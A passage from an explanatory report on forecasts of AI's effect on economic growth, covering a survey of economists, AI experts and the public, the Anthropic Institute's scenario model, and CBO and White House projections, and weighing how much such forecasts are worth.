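| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
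| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance software engineers | Can help in any home or factory | 14% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also cuts years of research to months or even days. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

Respondents then forecast the growth of American GDP, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario came true.

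| Median forecast, percent a year | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

These rates include population growth, so growth per person would be a little lower. No group's median forecast came near explosive growth, even with machines that outperform people at most mental and physical work. In the simple model of an economy run by machine workers, growth could easily reach 15 percent a year. The median economist evidently expects slow adoption and the tasks that still require people to prevent most of that growth.

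The economists' written explanations support this reading. In Karger and colleagues' summary, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some thought very capable AI might itself hold GDP down by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

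The ranges around the median forecasts are wide. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists typically gave an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent a year. AI experts' typical range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent, and a few respondents forecast growth well above 10 percent.

### What the disagreement is about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining every economist's range of forecasts into a single distribution and working out where its variance (a measure of spread) came from. The table shows their results for GDP growth in 2025–2029.

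| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the level of AI | 78.7% |
| Different growth forecasts from different economists, given the level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% |
| Different odds from different economists on the level of AI | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between them accounts for only about 16 percent of the spread, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect growth.

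A rough calculation from the survey's figures shows why. The median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Two economists could accept these figures but disagree about how fast AI will progress. A typical optimist gives the slow scenario a 17 percent chance and the rapid one 20 percent, while a typical pessimist gives them 60 and 7 percent. Yet their overall growth forecasts would be 2.6 and 2.3 percent.

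Now suppose two economists assign the same odds to each scenario, but one uses the lower-quartile growth forecast in every scenario and the other uses the upper-quartile one. Their overall forecasts are 2.0 and 2.9 percent. This 0.9-point gap, which comes from their disagreement about economics, is more than twice the gap produced by the other pair's disagreement about AI.

The survey result is much more lopsided than the rough calculation, partly because the survey's variance calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, some of their disagreement about AI is counted as disagreement about economics. The 0.3 percent attributed to AI is therefore probably too low, although the rough calculation also attributes more of the disagreement to economics than to AI.

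Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who both accept the rapid scenario could still imagine different machines, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots, or robots that can do almost anything. The researchers think this made little difference, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

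If they are right, agreement about AI's abilities would not end the dispute over growth and might even widen it, since the standard deviation of economists' combined forecasts rises from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points when they assume rapid progress. Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress higher odds but made similar economic forecasts. Evidence on output at firms that already use very capable AI would do more to settle the dispute than another record test score.

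### Scenarios from an AI company's institute

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that converts assumptions about AI into paths for growth, wages and jobs up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to those paths. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI, although the paper states that its views are the authors' own. Several outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, commented on an earlier version.

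Each scenario sets five features of AI:

- the share of tasks it affects
- how widely people use it for those tasks
- how much it raises productivity in each task
- how far it replaces workers instead of helping them
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated

A scenario also sets two labour-market frictions that affect unemployment. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so weak links limit growth, but less than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

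| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu's estimate, or slightly above it |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Forecasts by banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | *AI 2027* and models of artificial general intelligence |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of national income, down from 60 percent today, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive occupations are out of work. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, but pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34 percent higher. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the small effects on jobs so far are compatible with any of them.

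Growth of 15 percent is only half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and it would not necessarily mean a new growth mode. Nearly all of the gain comes from AI taking over or speeding up existing cognitive work, and the model stops in 2030. If there were then no new work for AI to take over, growth would fall back after a very large one-time increase in the level of output.

In this model, the extra ideas AI generates raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. But the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce runaway growth whatever the inputs. Korinek and colleagues therefore say the effect is probably a lower bound. This small effect is not evidence against the research loop in the paper Korinek co-wrote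 with Davidson, Halperin and others.

The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could make growth faster than in these scenarios, and financial crises, recessions and catastrophes, which could make it slower. It ends in 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various kinds of cognitive work, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. Using the median answers, their model projected that GDP in 2030 would be about 8 percent higher than without AI, which is roughly 2 extra percentage points of growth a year over four years. Yet the smaller public sample in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of only 2.4 percent. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers are only loosely comparable. Still, Americans seem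 to expect much slower growth than this model projects from the AI progress they expect.

### Official projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, expects far less. It assumes that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth in the business sector by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that this makes output in 2036 about 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

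In its February outlook, the CBO (2026) forecast that productivity would grow faster as more firms adopted generative AI, but that an ageing population would keep the labour supply growing slowly. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts average GDP growth at 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Bove reports that the agency expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year, which leaves growth of about 1.5 percent per person, below the old American rate of 2 percent even with AI.

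The CBO finished this forecast on 3 December 2025, before the 2026 advances in AI agents. The CBO also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, as it explained in January, so a small chance of a huge effect from AI would hardly change its figures. Bove notes that the CBO named AI as one of the main uncertainties.

The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects much higher growth, with GDP rising 3.0 percent a year over 11 years. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be about 12 percent larger than at the CBO's 1.8 percent. That gap is about twelve times the effect the CBO expects from AI, but both projections cover the whole economy, so the gap does not measure a disagreement about AI. Most other institutions are closer to the CBO. Karger and colleagues collected nine outside forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent,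 and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent.

Dynan and colleagues also considered larger effects. If AI added another 0.5 percentage points a year to business-sector productivity growth, GDP would be about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. In their most dramatic scenario, AI adds a full point. Like Korinek and colleagues, they gave no probabilities, because they thought doing so was "exceedingly difficult".

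### How much are these forecasts worth?

Forecasters have a poor record with technology booms. They were late to recognise the productivity boom of the late 1990s and then too ready to assume it would last.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the economists in the survey might similarly have relied too heavily on historical growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently. The economists in effect predict another general-purpose technology. Their forecasts imply that by 2030 AI will speed up total factor productivity growth about half as much as the computer boom did, and by 2050 about as much.

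Many of them have probably underestimated AI itself. In the slow scenario, which they gave a 39 percent chance, by the end of 2030 AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. By May 2026, the best model METR had tested succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took people roughly 16 hours. AI was therefore close to the scenario's level more than four years early. It had not clearly passed that level, because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work and the scenario also requires AI to match people on cost and reliability.

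Correcting that mistake would not lead economists to forecast a new growth mode. Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 rises only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent even if AI progress is rapid. They could be wrong by a factor of ten only if they were wrong about how AI progress affects growth. They have no track record on that question, because the last new growth mode began about two centuries ago. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and nobody can yet check whether their skill extends to forecasting growth in 2050.

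A median is also a poor guide to unlikely but extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent growth. Their median forecast is 2 percent, the same as for someone who thinks fast growth is impossible, but their average forecast is 3.3 percent. The survey's ranges therefore show better than its medians whether experts take a new growth mode seriously.

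The extreme scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, so growth of 2 percent would prove it wrong only if those assumptions had come true, whereas a forecast of 2.5 percent would be wrong either way. Using the scenario's 15 percent as a prediction also requires an estimate of how likely the assumptions are, which the scenario does not give.

Economists will be able to check the survey's first growth forecasts in 2030, but the result may not help much in judging between the overall forecast and the forecast for rapid AI progress. The two differ by only 0.8 percentage points, and average growth over five years can vary by about that much by chance.
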